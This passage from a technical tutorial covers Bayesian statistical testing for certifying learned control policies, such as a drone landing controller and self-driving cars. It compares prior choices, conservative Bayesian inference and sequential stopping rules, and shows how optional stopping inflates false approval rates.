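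The choice of prior matters much less when the data contain many passes and many failures. After 450 passes in 600 episodes, the posterior mean is 0.7492 with the uniform prior and 0.7496 with the Jeffreys prior. Two robotics papers, *Memory Without Curation* (2026) and *WarmPrior* (2026), use the uniform prior to show the uncertainty in their policies' success rates, and *WarmPrior* has 600 episodes for each method and task. The uniform prior is reasonable for comparing methods, but its use in these papers gives little support for using it in a safety test with no failures.

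### A policy that never fails

The uniform prior gives zero probability to p being exactly 1, so no run of clean episodes can make that value probable. In *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, Singpurwalla and Lai (2020) show what this means for certifying a system that will run N times in all. If the tester initially considers every possible number of successes equally likely, then after n clean runs the probability that all N succeed is (n + 1)/(N + 1). If a fleet will make 20,000 landings and the first 298 are clean, the probability that all 20,000 are clean is only 1.5%. For the same n, this probability falls towards zero as N grows.

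Singpurwalla and Lai say experimental scientists would balk at that, and statisticians responded by reserving some prior probability for the extreme cases. Jeffreys reserved equal shares for "every run succeeds" and "every run fails". Bernardo later reserved a share only for "every run succeeds". If that share is one half, the probability that the system never fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n clean runs, the same as for the third prior above. After 16 clean landings it is 0.944, so nearly all of the drone's posterior confidence of 0.953 comes from the probability that the policy never fails.

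The size of the reserved share is hard to justify. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) finds Jeffreys's own discussion unconvincing, since he thought one half too large and one quarter too small. For the drone, lowering the share for "never fails" from 50% to 25% raises the number of clean episodes needed from 16 to 37, and lowering it to 10% raises it to 75.

A point mass at p = 1 may suit a simple protection program that engineers have checked line by line, but it is hard to defend for a learned policy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats protection software as possibly free of faults but does not expect driving software to be, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. A drone landing in random gusts is closer to the driving case.

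The point mass also stops helping after the first failure, which proves that p is not 1. Only the uniform half of the prior then remains, and approval takes 472 episodes in total, including the failed one.

### Informative priors

An informative prior concentrates on values of p that the tester already considers likely. Zuliani and colleagues compared such priors with the uniform prior on their fuel controller, using eight combinations of sensor fault rates and p_req. In one combination, the test rejected the controller after 710 traces with the uniform prior and after 255 with the informative one, and the running time fell from 29 minutes to 11.

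The other seven combinations showed much smaller reductions. Three needed two or eight traces with either prior. In the remaining four, the informative prior reduced the count by 10% to 25%, for example from 1,626 to 1,463. The tables give a single count for each case with no measure of spread, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Zuliani and colleagues first estimated the true answer with their own Bayesian algorithm, then centred each informative prior on that estimate. Their published estimates for the 710-trace case took between 286 and 13,569 traces, depending on the precision. The saving of 455 traces does not account for these. Their comparison shows that an accurate prior shortens a test, but a tester who already had such an accurate estimate would have little reason to run one.

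A Beta(a, b) prior can be read as the uniform prior plus a − 1 passes and b − 1 failures from episodes the tester has not run. A tester who starts from Beta(201, 1) needs only 98 more clean landings, because the prior already counts as 200. If the same frozen policy made 200 clean landings under the same operating distribution, the tester can enter them as data and keep the uniform prior. If the landings came from an older policy or a cruder simulator, the tester has to justify how much weight to give them.

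An overconfident prior can also be impossible to correct with data. Zuliani and colleagues warn that if a prior gives zero probability to some range of p, the posterior will too, whatever the data. A tester who rules out every p below 0.99 will therefore approve the policy however many test landings fail.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most assessors have a few definite beliefs about a system but no complete prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that forcing them to supply one "adds extra, unjustified assumptions", and uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the lowest posterior confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

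For the drone, the assessor might state a probability θ that the policy has reached an engineering goal of p ≥ 0.999. The assessor also sets an upper limit on how reliable any drone could be, since a motor can fail even under a perfect policy. Infinitely many priors fit both statements.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst of them has only two points. With no failures, it places the probability θ exactly at p = 0.999 and the remaining 1 − θ just below 0.99. Among policies that reach the goal, one at 0.999 is the least likely to produce a clean run. Among policies that violate the requirement, one just below 0.99 is the most likely to. This makes the clean run as weak a piece of evidence as the stated beliefs allow. The lowest possible posterior confidence is

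θ × 0.999^n / (θ × 0.999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.99^n)

It reaches 0.95 after 83 clean episodes if θ is 0.9, after 326 if θ is 0.5 and after 569 if θ is 0.1.

The middle figure shows how much the required number of episodes depends on the shape of the prior. The prior with half its weight on "never fails" also gives about a 50% probability to p ≥ 0.999, but it requires 16 episodes instead of 326. An assessor whose evidence supports only the 50% probability has no grounds for choosing the prior that requires fewer episodes.

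The uniform prior needs slightly fewer episodes than the worst-case prior with θ = 0.5, even though it assigns only a 1% probability to the requirement being met. This is because 90% of the uniform prior lies below p = 0.90, and clean episodes rule out these policies quickly. After 50 clean episodes, less than 0.5% of the posterior lies below p = 0.90. The worst-case prior, however, places all the probability that the policy fails the requirement where clean episodes take longest to reduce it.

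### The autonomous-vehicle study

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to fatal accidents involving self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and the hypothetical manufacturer aimed to make its cars 100 times safer. The table shows how many fatality-free miles each method requires before an assessor can claim, with 95% confidence, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

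| Method | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Classical test, from a RAND Corporation study | 275 million |
| Uniform prior | 275 million (one mile's difference) |
| Conservative, 90% prior belief that the car meets the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative, 10% prior belief | 476 million |

A 90% prior belief cuts the required driving by three quarters, to 69 million miles, even under the worst prior consistent with that belief. That is still a lot of driving, and the reduction depends entirely on the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

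Once an accident happens, the strong prior belief makes the claim harder to support. To support a claim of at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles after one fatality, the uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method with 90% prior belief requires 3.88 billion. A car that met the goal would be very unlikely to have had the accident, so the accident is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. Without a limit on how reliable the car could be, the worst-case prior could place its 90% on a car that never fails, and a single fatality would then permanently reduce the conservative confidence to zero.

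The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the stated goal, so a prior belief that p ≥ 0.999 gives no confidence in a p_req of 0.9995, however many episodes pass without failure. Another restriction is that the worst prior depends on the question being asked. If θ is 0.5, the prior that is worst for posterior confidence predicts a 0.55% chance that the first landing fails. The earlier worst-case formula for the next episode, which assigns the doubt to policies that always crash, gives just over 50% for the same θ. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another leads to unjustified optimism.

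### Later extensions

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for a different quantity, the probability that software handles its next m demands without failure. The test they use for comparison requires 4,602 failure-free demands under the uniform prior. When they keep only a few of that prior's probabilities, such as its 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and take the worst prior that agrees with them, the requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 52,000 demands.

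The uniform prior is therefore far from the most cautious choice. The gap is large partly because more than 99.9% of the prior probability could go anywhere above a very low failure rate. Salako and Muhammad note that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

Other extensions deal with evidence collected before a change, a common problem for policies that developers keep retraining. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles and then receives a software update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no further miles. It needs about 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor strongly believed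 that the old version met the goal but knows only that the new one is probably no worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers the same car driven in winter and then in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, adding the winter evidence raises the conservative confidence from 0.844 to 0.899, and further winter driving would add little. A tester with thousands of failure-free episodes from an earlier policy should expect a similar reduction in their value as evidence.

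In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that the method also covers failures whose type nobody recorded. They also address the objection that nobody could have chosen the worst prior in advance, since it depends on the test results. They respond that the worst prior describes what someone with the same evidence could have believed, not what the assessor believes, and that this person's doubts would be justified.

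### The dispute over priors

Zuliani and colleagues consider the uniform prior adequate for practical purposes. They argue that sampling takes little computation in statistical model checking, and that enough data will overcome even a fairly inaccurate prior. The drone example supports them, since under the conservative method each tenfold reduction in the prior odds that the policy meets its goal requires only about 254 more clean episodes, which may take a few minutes to simulate. Belzner and Wirsing also use the uniform prior for learned policies.

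This argument weakens as the requirement becomes stricter. If p_req were 0.9999 and the goal 0.99999, each tenfold reduction would add about 25,600 episodes. That may still be practical in a fast simulator, but not with a real drone. Zhao and colleagues are describing such cases when they call the conclusions "seriously sensitive" to the prior, because road tests are expensive and may contain no failures.

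In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) estimate a system's unknown transition probabilities from samples without using a prior. They avoid credible intervals because these need a prior "which we cannot justify". They want a guarantee that holds for every possible value of the probability, so they also reject methods that reach the stated confidence only on average over a uniform distribution. They recommend two classical confidence intervals, one of which is the exact interval described earlier for ten clean landings. They would accept Bayesian methods if the prior distribution were known.

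In the drone example, avoiding a prior barely changes the amount of testing. The one-sided exact interval requires 299 clean episodes, one more than the uniform prior requires. Without a prior, however, the tester has no posterior confidence to report and cannot use evidence from outside the test.

For a policy that runs in a fast simulator, the dispute matters little in practice, because 569 clean episodes are enough under every prior considered here for the drone. When episodes are hard to obtain, the worst-case approach is easier to defend. If the test is too short to overcome the prior, the prior determines the result, so the assessor should rely only on the parts of it that evidence supports.

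### Stating and checking the prior

The tester should write down the prior, p_req and c_req before the first test episode. Otherwise, the tester could too easily find a prior under which the policy passes after seeing the results. The same document should name at least two alternative priors, including one more sceptical than the main choice.

The tester then has to justify the prior. It helps to state the prior probability that the policy meets the requirement, and how many clean episodes the prior is equivalent to. If that probability is 90%, the tester should be able to point to evidence such as a record showing that most earlier policies from the same training process met the requirement. Salako and Muhammad (2026) list other suitable evidence, including independent test results, robustness analyses and experience with comparable systems. They also recommend formal methods for eliciting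 expert judgement, which make the reasoning easier to inspect. The tester should separately justify any point mass at "never fails" and any range of p that the prior gives zero probability.

After the test, the tester reports the posterior confidence under every prior on the list. For the drone, a report might look like this.

| Prior | Posterior confidence after 200 clean episodes | After 400 clean episodes |
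|---|---|---|
| Uniform (main choice) | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Jeffreys | 0.96 | Above 0.99 |
| Worst case, 50% belief that p ≥ 0.999 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Worst case, 10% belief that p ≥ 0.999 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

After 200 clean episodes, the policy passes only under the Jeffreys prior, so a tester who reported that result alone would hide how much it depends on the prior. After 400, the policy passes under all of the first three priors, and only an assessor who began with serious doubts would still object. Whoever decides whether to fly the drone can then ask whether there is any reason for such doubts.

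## Running the test: posterior threshold, Bayes factor or credible interval

Once the rule, p_req, c_req and the prior are fixed, the tester can start running episodes using one of three procedures from the literature. All three count passes and failures one episode at a time and update the same Beta posterior, but they differ in when they stop.

### Stopping on posterior confidence

Belzner and Wirsing use the simplest procedure.

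Inputs: the finished policy, a simulator, the safety rule, p_req and c_req.

1. Set the number of passes s and the number of failures v to zero.
2. Draw a new starting state and run one episode.
3. Score the episode with the zero-cost test. Add 1 to s if it passes and 1 to v if it fails.
4. Compute the posterior confidence C = 1 − F(p_req), where F is the cumulative distribution function of Beta(s+1, v+1).
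5. If C ≥ c_req, stop and approve the policy.
6. If 1 − C ≥ c_req, stop and reject it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Output: approval or rejection.

With p_req = 0.95 and c_req = 0.99, the drone is approved after 89 landings if all of them succeed. If only the third landing fails, it is approved after 129 landings in total.

However, the loop rejects the policy immediately if the first or second landing fails. Posterior confidence starts at 0.05 under the uniform prior, and the loop rejects the policy when it falls to 0.01. A failure on the first landing lowers it to 0.0025, and a failure on the second lowers it to 0.007. Even a policy with p = 0.99 therefore has a 2% chance of being rejected within its first two landings.

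Stricter requirements cause a worse problem, because the loop can reject a policy that has never failed. With p_req = 0.99 and c_req = 0.95, it rejects when the posterior confidence is 0.05 or less. The uniform prior starts that confidence at 0.01, and one clean landing raises it only to 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. The loop rejects after one clean landing whenever p_req² is at least c_req. Belzner and Wirsing's experiments avoid this because they combine a p_req of 0.85 or 0.9 with a c_req of 0.98. Other testers can avoid it by skipping step 6 for the first 50 or so episodes, or by setting a separate, much lower threshold for rejection.

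### Stopping on the Bayes factor

The sequential Bayes factor test stops when the data favour one answer strongly enough. The Bayes factor B is the probability of the data if p ≥ p_req, divided by their probability if p < p_req. Each hypothesis covers a range of values of p, so each probability is an average over that range, weighted by the prior.

With a Beta prior, Zuliani and colleagues reduce this to a short formula:

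B = (π1/π0) × (1/F(p_req) − 1)

Here π0 is the prior probability that the requirement is met, π1 is the prior probability that it is not, and F is again the cumulative distribution function of the posterior. Under the uniform prior, π0 = 1 − p_req and π1 = p_req.

Inputs: the policy, a simulator, the safety rule, p_req, a prior and a threshold T greater than 1.

1. Set s and v to zero.
2. Run one episode, score it and update s or v.
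3. Compute B.
4. If B > T, stop and accept that the policy meets the requirement.
5. If B < 1/T, stop and accept that it does not. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Output: one of the two hypotheses, together with the final value of B.

B is 1 before the first episode, whatever the prior, so this test cannot start close to rejection. If the drone fails its first landing, B falls to 0.048. With T = 1,000, rejection requires B below 0.001, so the test continues where Belzner and Wirsing's loop would have stopped.

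Das and Prabhakar use separate thresholds for the two verdicts. Their test approves the policy when the Bayes factor B ≥ 1/β and rejects it when B ≤ α, where β is the intended limit on false approvals and α the intended limit on false rejections. A tester who considers false approval much worse can set β = 0.001 and α = 0.1. Approval then requires a Bayes factor of at least 1,000 in favor of the policy, while rejection requires a factor of only 10 against it.

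They also check less often, computing B after 1 episode, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. Fewer checks make it less likely that a lucky or unlucky streak ends the test, but the test can run past the point where it could have stopped. If B would cross the threshold at episode 44, the next check isn't until episode 64. In their pseudocode each check also draws a new sample, so by then the algorithm has run 127 episodes. Keeping the earlier episodes would avoid the extra 63.

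The classical sequential probability ratio test compares two exact values of p instead of two ranges. Zuliani points out that it is the Bayes factor test for two exact values with equal prior probabilities. If a tester compares p = 0.96 with p = 0.94, for example, each pass multiplies B by 0.96/0.94, or about 1.02, and each failure multiplies it by 0.04/0.06, or about 0.67. The tester has to accept either verdict when the true p lies between the two values. The Bayes factor test for ranges does not need a gap between them, although testers can add one.

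### Converting one threshold into the other

The first two procedures use the same posterior, so a threshold for one always has an equivalent for the other. Since C = 1 − F(p_req), the Bayes factor formula becomes

B = (π1/π0) × C / (1 − C)

and solving for C gives

C = π0 × B / (π0 × B + π1)

Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. Pawel and Held (2026) state in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* that, when the hypotheses are that a quantity lies above or below a given value, stopping on the Bayes factor is equivalent to stopping on the posterior probability with a threshold adjusted for the prior odds.

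The table shows the thresholds of Belzner and Wirsing's loop converted into Bayes factors under the uniform prior. The first two rows use the values from their experiments, and the third uses the drone's requirement.

| p_req | c_req | Approve when B reaches | Reject when B is at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 278 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 441 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 1,881 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 1,881 | 5.2 |

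Approval and rejection require very different amounts of evidence, even though they look symmetric when stated as posterior confidence. For the drone, approval requires data that favour the requirement by 1,881 to 1, while rejection requires data that count against it by only about 5 to 1. In the last row, the loop rejects even when the data favour the policy by 5 to 1, which is why one clean landing does not prevent rejection.

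This asymmetry comes from the prior odds of 19 to 1 or 99 to 1 against the policy, and a tester who does not believe those odds should not use them. Suppose the tester gives the two hypotheses equal probability and spreads each half evenly over that hypothesis's range. The drone then needs a Bayes factor of only 99 for a posterior confidence of 0.99, which it reaches after 35 clean landings instead of 89.

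### The fuel-controller test

Zuliani and colleagues applied the Bayes factor test, with T = 1,000, to their fuel controller's rule against going a full second without fuel. In their model, three of the controller's sensors fail at random and recover after one second. They ran the test at four fault rates, and the table gives the results along with their separate estimates of p.

| Mean seconds between faults in each of the three sensors | Estimated p | Verdict at p_req = 0.9 | Verdict at p_req = 0.99 |
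|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.36 | Rejected after 8 traces | Rejected after 2 |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0.85 | Rejected after 710 | Rejected after 8 |
| 20, 10, 20 | 0.98 | Accepted after 44 | Rejected after 1,626 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.997 | Accepted after 44 | Accepted after 239 |

The test took longer when p was close to p_req. In the two long runs, the estimated p was 0.85 with a threshold of 0.9, and 0.98 with a threshold of 0.99. The longest run took 3,995 seconds on a desktop computer, of which the Bayes factor calculations took about one second. Checking after every episode therefore adds almost nothing to the run time when the simulator is slow.

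The counts of 44 and 239 are exactly what the formula gives for runs with no failures. After 239 clean traces, F(0.99) = 0.99^240, or about 0.090, so

B = 99 × (1/0.0896 − 1) ≈ 1,006

One trace earlier, B is still below 1,000. At p_req = 0.9, the formula first exceeds 1,000 after 44 clean traces.

The posterior confidence these results support depends on the prior. Zuliani and colleagues describe theirs as uniform, with the two hypotheses equally likely. A single uniform prior can't meet both conditions at p_req = 0.99, because it gives the requirement only a 1% chance of being met. A prior that spreads half its probability evenly from 0.99 to 1 and the other half evenly from 0 to 0.99 does fit the description. Under that prior, 239 clean traces give a posterior confidence of 0.999. Under the plain uniform prior, they give only 0.91, and reaching 0.999 would require 687 clean traces.

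At p_req = 0.9 the difference is smaller, because the uniform prior gives the requirement a prior probability of 10%. After the 44 clean traces, the posterior confidence is 0.991. The tester should also report the prior odds, because readers can't work out the posterior confidence from "accepted with T = 1,000" alone.

### Stopping on precision

The third procedure estimates p and needs no p_req. It stops when a credible interval of fixed width contains enough of the posterior probability. Zuliani and colleagues give the following algorithm.

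Inputs: the policy, a simulator, the safety rule, a Beta prior, a half-width δ and a required coverage c.

1. Set s and v to zero.
2. Run one episode, score it and update s or v.
3. Compute the posterior mean, which is (s + 1) / (s + v + 2) under the uniform prior.
4. Form the interval from δ below the mean to δ above it. If it extends past 1, use the interval from 1 − 2δ to 1. If it extends below 0, use the interval from 0 to 2δ.
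5. Compute the posterior probability that p lies in the interval.
6. If this probability is at least c, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Output: the interval and the posterior mean.

With half-width δ = 0.01 and coverage c = 0.99, the test stops after 227 episodes if the policy never fails. The credible interval is then 0.98 to 1, and the estimated success probability is 228/229, or about 0.996. The estimate is below 1 because the uniform prior allows for failures not yet seen.

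A tester can also use an interval to reach a verdict. If the whole interval lies above p_req, the posterior confidence is at least c, so the 227 clean episodes would support approval at 0.95, 0.97 or 0.98. They would be inconclusive at 0.99, because the interval contains that value. To approve at a given p_req, a tester therefore needs an interval no wider than the gap between p_req and 1. If the width equals that gap and no episode fails, the third procedure is identical to the first.

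An interval estimate can be inconclusive, as one was for the fuel controller. In the setting that the test rejected at a threshold of 0.99 after 1,626 traces, the estimation procedure stopped after 1,121 traces with p = 0.984 ± 0.01, an interval that includes 0.99. A second run with a coverage of 0.999 gave 0.978 ± 0.01, which lies entirely below the threshold.

### Choosing by purpose

A tester deciding whether the drone may fly should use posterior confidence as the stopping rule. The required confidence follows from how bad it would be to clear an unsafe drone compared with grounding a safe one, and the result is the probability the decision-maker needs. The Bayes factor test can give the same verdict, but only if the tester adjusts the threshold T for the prior odds.

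The Bayes factor is more useful for reporting strength of evidence to people who disagree about how likely the policy was to be safe, because each reader can multiply it by their own prior odds. After the 239 clean traces, readers who began with a 1%, 10% or 50% belief that the requirement was met end at 91%, 99.1% and 99.9% respectively. Pawel and Held give Jeffreys's conventional labels, in which a Bayes factor of 3 is "substantial" evidence and 10 is "strong".

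The Bayes factor still depends on how the prior spreads its probability within each hypothesis. The figure of 1,006 assumes an even spread, which puts most of the probability below 0.99 on policies that fail often and would almost never produce 239 clean traces. If the alternatives are instead a policy at 0.999 and one just below 0.99, as in the worst-case prior of conservative Bayesian inference, the same traces give a Bayes factor of only 8.7, below Jeffreys's mark for strong evidence. The tester should report the spread along with the Bayes factor.

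Interval estimation is the right choice when nobody has set p_req yet, when several users have different thresholds, or when engineers want to know how much a policy improved. *SReach* (Wang, Zuliani and colleagues, 2014), a tool for systems that mix continuous motion with random events, likewise offers hypothesis tests for yes-or-no questions and interval estimation for estimating a probability.

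Estimating a probability can take much longer than testing whether it exceeds a threshold. In one of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, a quadcopter controller, analysing each sample took about 14 minutes, and the estimate took 227 samples and 52 hours in total. All 227 samples gave the same result, so a Bayes factor test of whether the probability exceeded 0.9, with T = 1,000, would have stopped after 44 samples, or about 10 hours. Zuliani and colleagues found that estimation can also be faster than testing. The hypothesis test is slowest when p is close to p_req, but their estimation procedure is fastest when p is close to 0 or 1, even if p is also close to p_req.

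### When the test runs out of episodes

If p is very close to p_req, either of the first two procedures can run for a long time. According to Zuliani, the number of samples in the Bayes factor test grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between p and p_req, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of samples. In practice the tester caps the number of samples, which adds a third output, "undecided". Belzner and Wirsing stop after 1,000 episodes in their experiments and report the posterior confidence at that point.

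Suppose the tester caps the drone's test at 200 landings, and the drone passes 195 and fails 5. The posterior confidence is 0.94, between the rejection threshold of 0.01 and the approval threshold of 0.99, so the test is undecided. The Bayes factor is about 295, far above Jeffreys's threshold for "strong" evidence. A tester who had started with equal prior odds would have a posterior confidence of 0.997 and would approve the policy. The tester should therefore report the counts, the posterior confidence and the prior along with the "undecided" result, so that readers can see how strong the evidence is and how much the result depends on the prior.

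An undecided policy should not fly, because it has not reached the required confidence. But it has not failed either, and further testing may still clear it. The tester should decide before the test what happens next, such as another 200 landings or a return to training. If the tester instead extends the cap whenever the result is disappointing, the cap does not limit the test. Zuliani's survey describes another approach, in which a test that runs out of time reports a p-value for each hypothesis and leaves the choice to the user. This makes the uncertainty clear, but the user then decides after seeing the data.

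In Das and Prabhakar's test for nested requirements, the inner verdicts may be wrong, so the test requires p to differ from the threshold by a margin before it accepts or rejects. If the true p lies within that margin, the test may never reach a verdict, however many episodes it runs, so it needs a cap on the number of episodes.

### Requiring precision as well as a verdict

Procedures that stop as soon as they reach a verdict can reach the wrong one if the early data are unrepresentative. Pawel and Held plot a simulation in which the Bayes factor passed 3 in favour of the wrong hypothesis after about 20 observations, but was above 10 in favour of the right one after about 50. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (Kazin, 2026) proposes stopping only when the credible interval is narrow enough and gives a clear verdict.

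Kazin tested this on simulated coins, counting a coin as practically fair if its chance of heads lay between 0.45 and 0.55. A verdict required the shortest 95% credible interval to lie completely inside or completely outside this range. The table compares three stopping rules on 5,000 sequences from a fair coin, each capped at 1,500 tosses.

| Stop when | Sequences with a verdict | Sequences wrongly judged unfair | Median tosses |
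|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict is clear (after at least 30 tosses) | 98.2% | About 6% | 521 |
| The interval is no wider than 0.08 | 37.9% | 0% | 599 |
| Both conditions hold | 97.8% | 0% | 627 |

In one sequence Kazin chose as an illustration, the first rule stopped at toss 126 and wrongly classified the coin as unfair, because 63.5% of the tosses so far had been heads. The second rule stopped at toss 598 without a verdict. The combined rule stopped at toss 804 and correctly classified the coin as fair.

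The combined rule removed the false verdicts and needed about 5% more tosses than the precision rule, but it did less well on coins at the edge of the range. When the true chance of heads was 0.55, it reached a verdict in only 19% of sequences and classified the coin as unfair in about 10%. The combined rule therefore reduces the need for an "undecided" outcome but doesn't remove it.

Kazin's simulated coins had a true chance of heads between 0.5 and 0.8, but safety tests usually concern values close to 1, where the precision condition has a different effect. If every landing succeeds, the drone's 95% interval is narrower than 0.08 after 35 landings, so the condition does not delay approval, which comes at the 89th. It mainly prevents early rejection. After a failure on the first landing, the interval runs from 0 to 0.78, so the combined rule continues testing and can still approve the drone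 at the 129th landing if the rest succeed.

It also makes the test much slower to reject a terrible policy. The interval narrows most slowly when p is near 0.5, so a drone that crashes half the time would have to make about 600 landings before the combined rule could reject it. That is tolerable in a fast simulator but impractical with real drones. Kazin notes that the precision condition works much like a minimum number of observations. For a safety test, requiring a fixed number of episodes before any rejection is therefore probably better, although the coin results suggest that 30 can be too few.

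## How often the test is wrong when it is checked after every episode

Each of these procedures checks the counts after every episode and stops as soon as the result is good enough, which statisticians call optional stopping. Every check gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. Optional stopping invalidates the error rates of classical tests designed for a fixed number of observations. Bayesians have long claimed that it does not affect their tests, and whether that is true depends on which error rate they mean.

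### What the 1/T theorem proves

Zuliani and colleagues prove that a Bayes factor test with threshold T makes each kind of error with probability at most 1/T. With T = 1,000, the limit is 0.1%, however often the tester checks.

The test approves only after a sequence of passes and failures with a Bayes factor above T. By definition, such a sequence is less than 1/T times as probable if the requirement is not met as it is if the requirement is met. The probabilities of all the approving sequences add up to at most 1 if the requirement is met, so they add up to at most 1/T if it is not. This second sum is the probability of false approval. The argument for false rejection is the same with the hypotheses swapped.

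However, the proof averages over all values of p that fail the requirement (those below p_req), weighted by the prior, so the theorem limits only the average false approval rate. Policies that crash half the time almost never pass, which lowers the average, and a policy whose p is just below p_req can have a much higher false approval rate than the average.

Zuliani and colleagues also give an error bound for their interval procedure, but the bound is harder to interpret. For the credible interval from 0.98 to 1 with 99% coverage, their formula gives a bound of 0.02%. This can't be a bound on the chance that the interval misses p, because the posterior puts almost 1% of its probability outside the interval. The derivation treats the interval as a hypothesis fixed beforehand, although the interval depends on the data.

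### Three meanings of "immune to optional stopping"

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, separate three claims that different authors make about Bayesian tests.

**The posterior does not depend on the stopping rule.** Fifty-eight clean landings give the same posterior whether the tester planned 58 or stopped there because the result looked good. The decision to stop depends only on the landings already observed, so it adds no information about the policy. This holds only if the prior does not depend on the rule either. Some default priors do, and Hendriksen and colleagues give one of Jeffreys's priors as an example.

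The Bayes factor is calibrated under any stopping rule. For example, a test is 20 times as likely to stop at a Bayes factor of 20 if the policy meets the requirement as it is if the policy does not. To see why, consider all the sequences of episode results at which the rule stops with a Bayes factor of exactly B. Each sequence is B times as probable if the requirement is met as it is if the requirement is not met, so their total probabilities have the same ratio.

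*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) describes a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. He ran 40,000 simulated experiments, half under each hypothesis, and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, the two hypotheses were still true in about that ratio. But for each experiment under the alternative hypothesis, Rouder drew the true parameter from the prior, so the result describes a population that matches the prior.

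By the 1/T theorem, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches T in favour of the wrong hypothesis is at most 1/T. Hendriksen and colleagues call this guarantee "semi-frequentist" because it holds for every p only if the hypothesis being protected from wrongful rejection contains a single value. When that hypothesis covers a range, as "p is below p_req" does, the limit holds only on average over the prior.

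### A test worked by hand

Suppose p_req and c_req are both 0.95, the prior is uniform and the tester runs at most 100 episodes. Suppose also, for now, that the tester can stop early to approve the policy but not to reject it.

The posterior confidence reaches 0.95 after 58 episodes if none fails, and after 92 if one fails. With two failures it would take 123 episodes, which is past the cap, so the test can approve the policy only after episode 58 or episode 92.

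Take a policy with p just below 0.95. Its chance of 58 passes in a row is

0.95^58 ≈ 0.051

To win approval at episode 92, it must fail exactly once, and the failure must come in the first 58 episodes, since otherwise the test would already have approved it. There are 58 places for the failure, and the other 91 episodes must pass:

58 × 0.05 × 0.95^91 ≈ 0.027

The total is 7.8%, although one might expect 5% from a c_req of 0.95. The table compares this rule with one that uses the same threshold but checks only once, at episode 100.

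| True p | Chance of approval, checking after every episode | Chance of approval, one check at episode 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 0.94 | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Just below 0.95 | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.98 | 49% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 79% | 74% |

Frequent checking makes approval more likely for good and bad policies alike.

These results are consistent with the 1/T theorem. Under the uniform prior, a posterior confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 361, so the theorem limits the average false approval rate to 1/361, or 0.28%. The actual average over all p below 0.95 is 0.12%. The policy at the edge has a false approval rate 28 times the theorem's limit, but policies like it make up a small part of the prior.

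### What c_req limits

Belzner and Wirsing describe c_req as capping the rates of false approval and false rejection at 1 − c_req. If we add their rejection step to the example, we can also test whether this holds.

With that step, the loop rejects any policy that fails within its first six episodes. This lowers the chance of approving the policy at the edge only slightly, to 7.5%, which is still above the 5% limit. False rejections are more common. A policy with p = 0.99 has a 5.9% chance of failing within six episodes, and one with p = 0.96 has a 22% chance. Averaged over every p that meets the requirement, the false rejection rate is at least 14%, which also exceeds the limit.

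c_req does limit the share of verdicts that are wrong. Every approval has a posterior confidence of at least 0.95, so if the tester draws many policies from the prior, at most 5% of the approved ones will violate the requirement. In the approve-only example, the share is 4.9%. Likewise, at most 5% of the rejected policies will meet the requirement. The test can still reject 14% of the good policies, because only one policy in 20 is good under the uniform prior, so the wrongly rejected ones are a small share of all rejections.

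### Why the rate grows without a cap

If the tester raises the cap, the approve-only test gets more chances to approve the policy at the edge.

| Cap on episodes | Chance of approving a policy just below 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 58 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 7.8% |
| 130 | 9.7% |
| 160 | 11.0% |
| 200 | 12.2% |

The drone's requirement, with a c_req of 0.99, has the same problem. With a cap of 200 landings, an approve-only test would approve a drone just below 0.95 about 2.5% of the time instead of 1%.

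In a long test, the posterior confidence reaches 0.95 when the number of passes is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average for a policy with p = 0.95. Such a policy has about a 5% chance of reaching this threshold at any one check. But the number of passes above average fluctuates as the test continues, and the law of the iterated logarithm implies that it will eventually exceed any fixed number of standard deviations. An approve-only test with no cap on the number of episodes is therefore certain to approve a policy with p = 0.95. A policy with p = 0.949 will eventually stay below the threshold, so its chance of approval is less than 100%, but that chance approaches 100% as p approaches 0.95.

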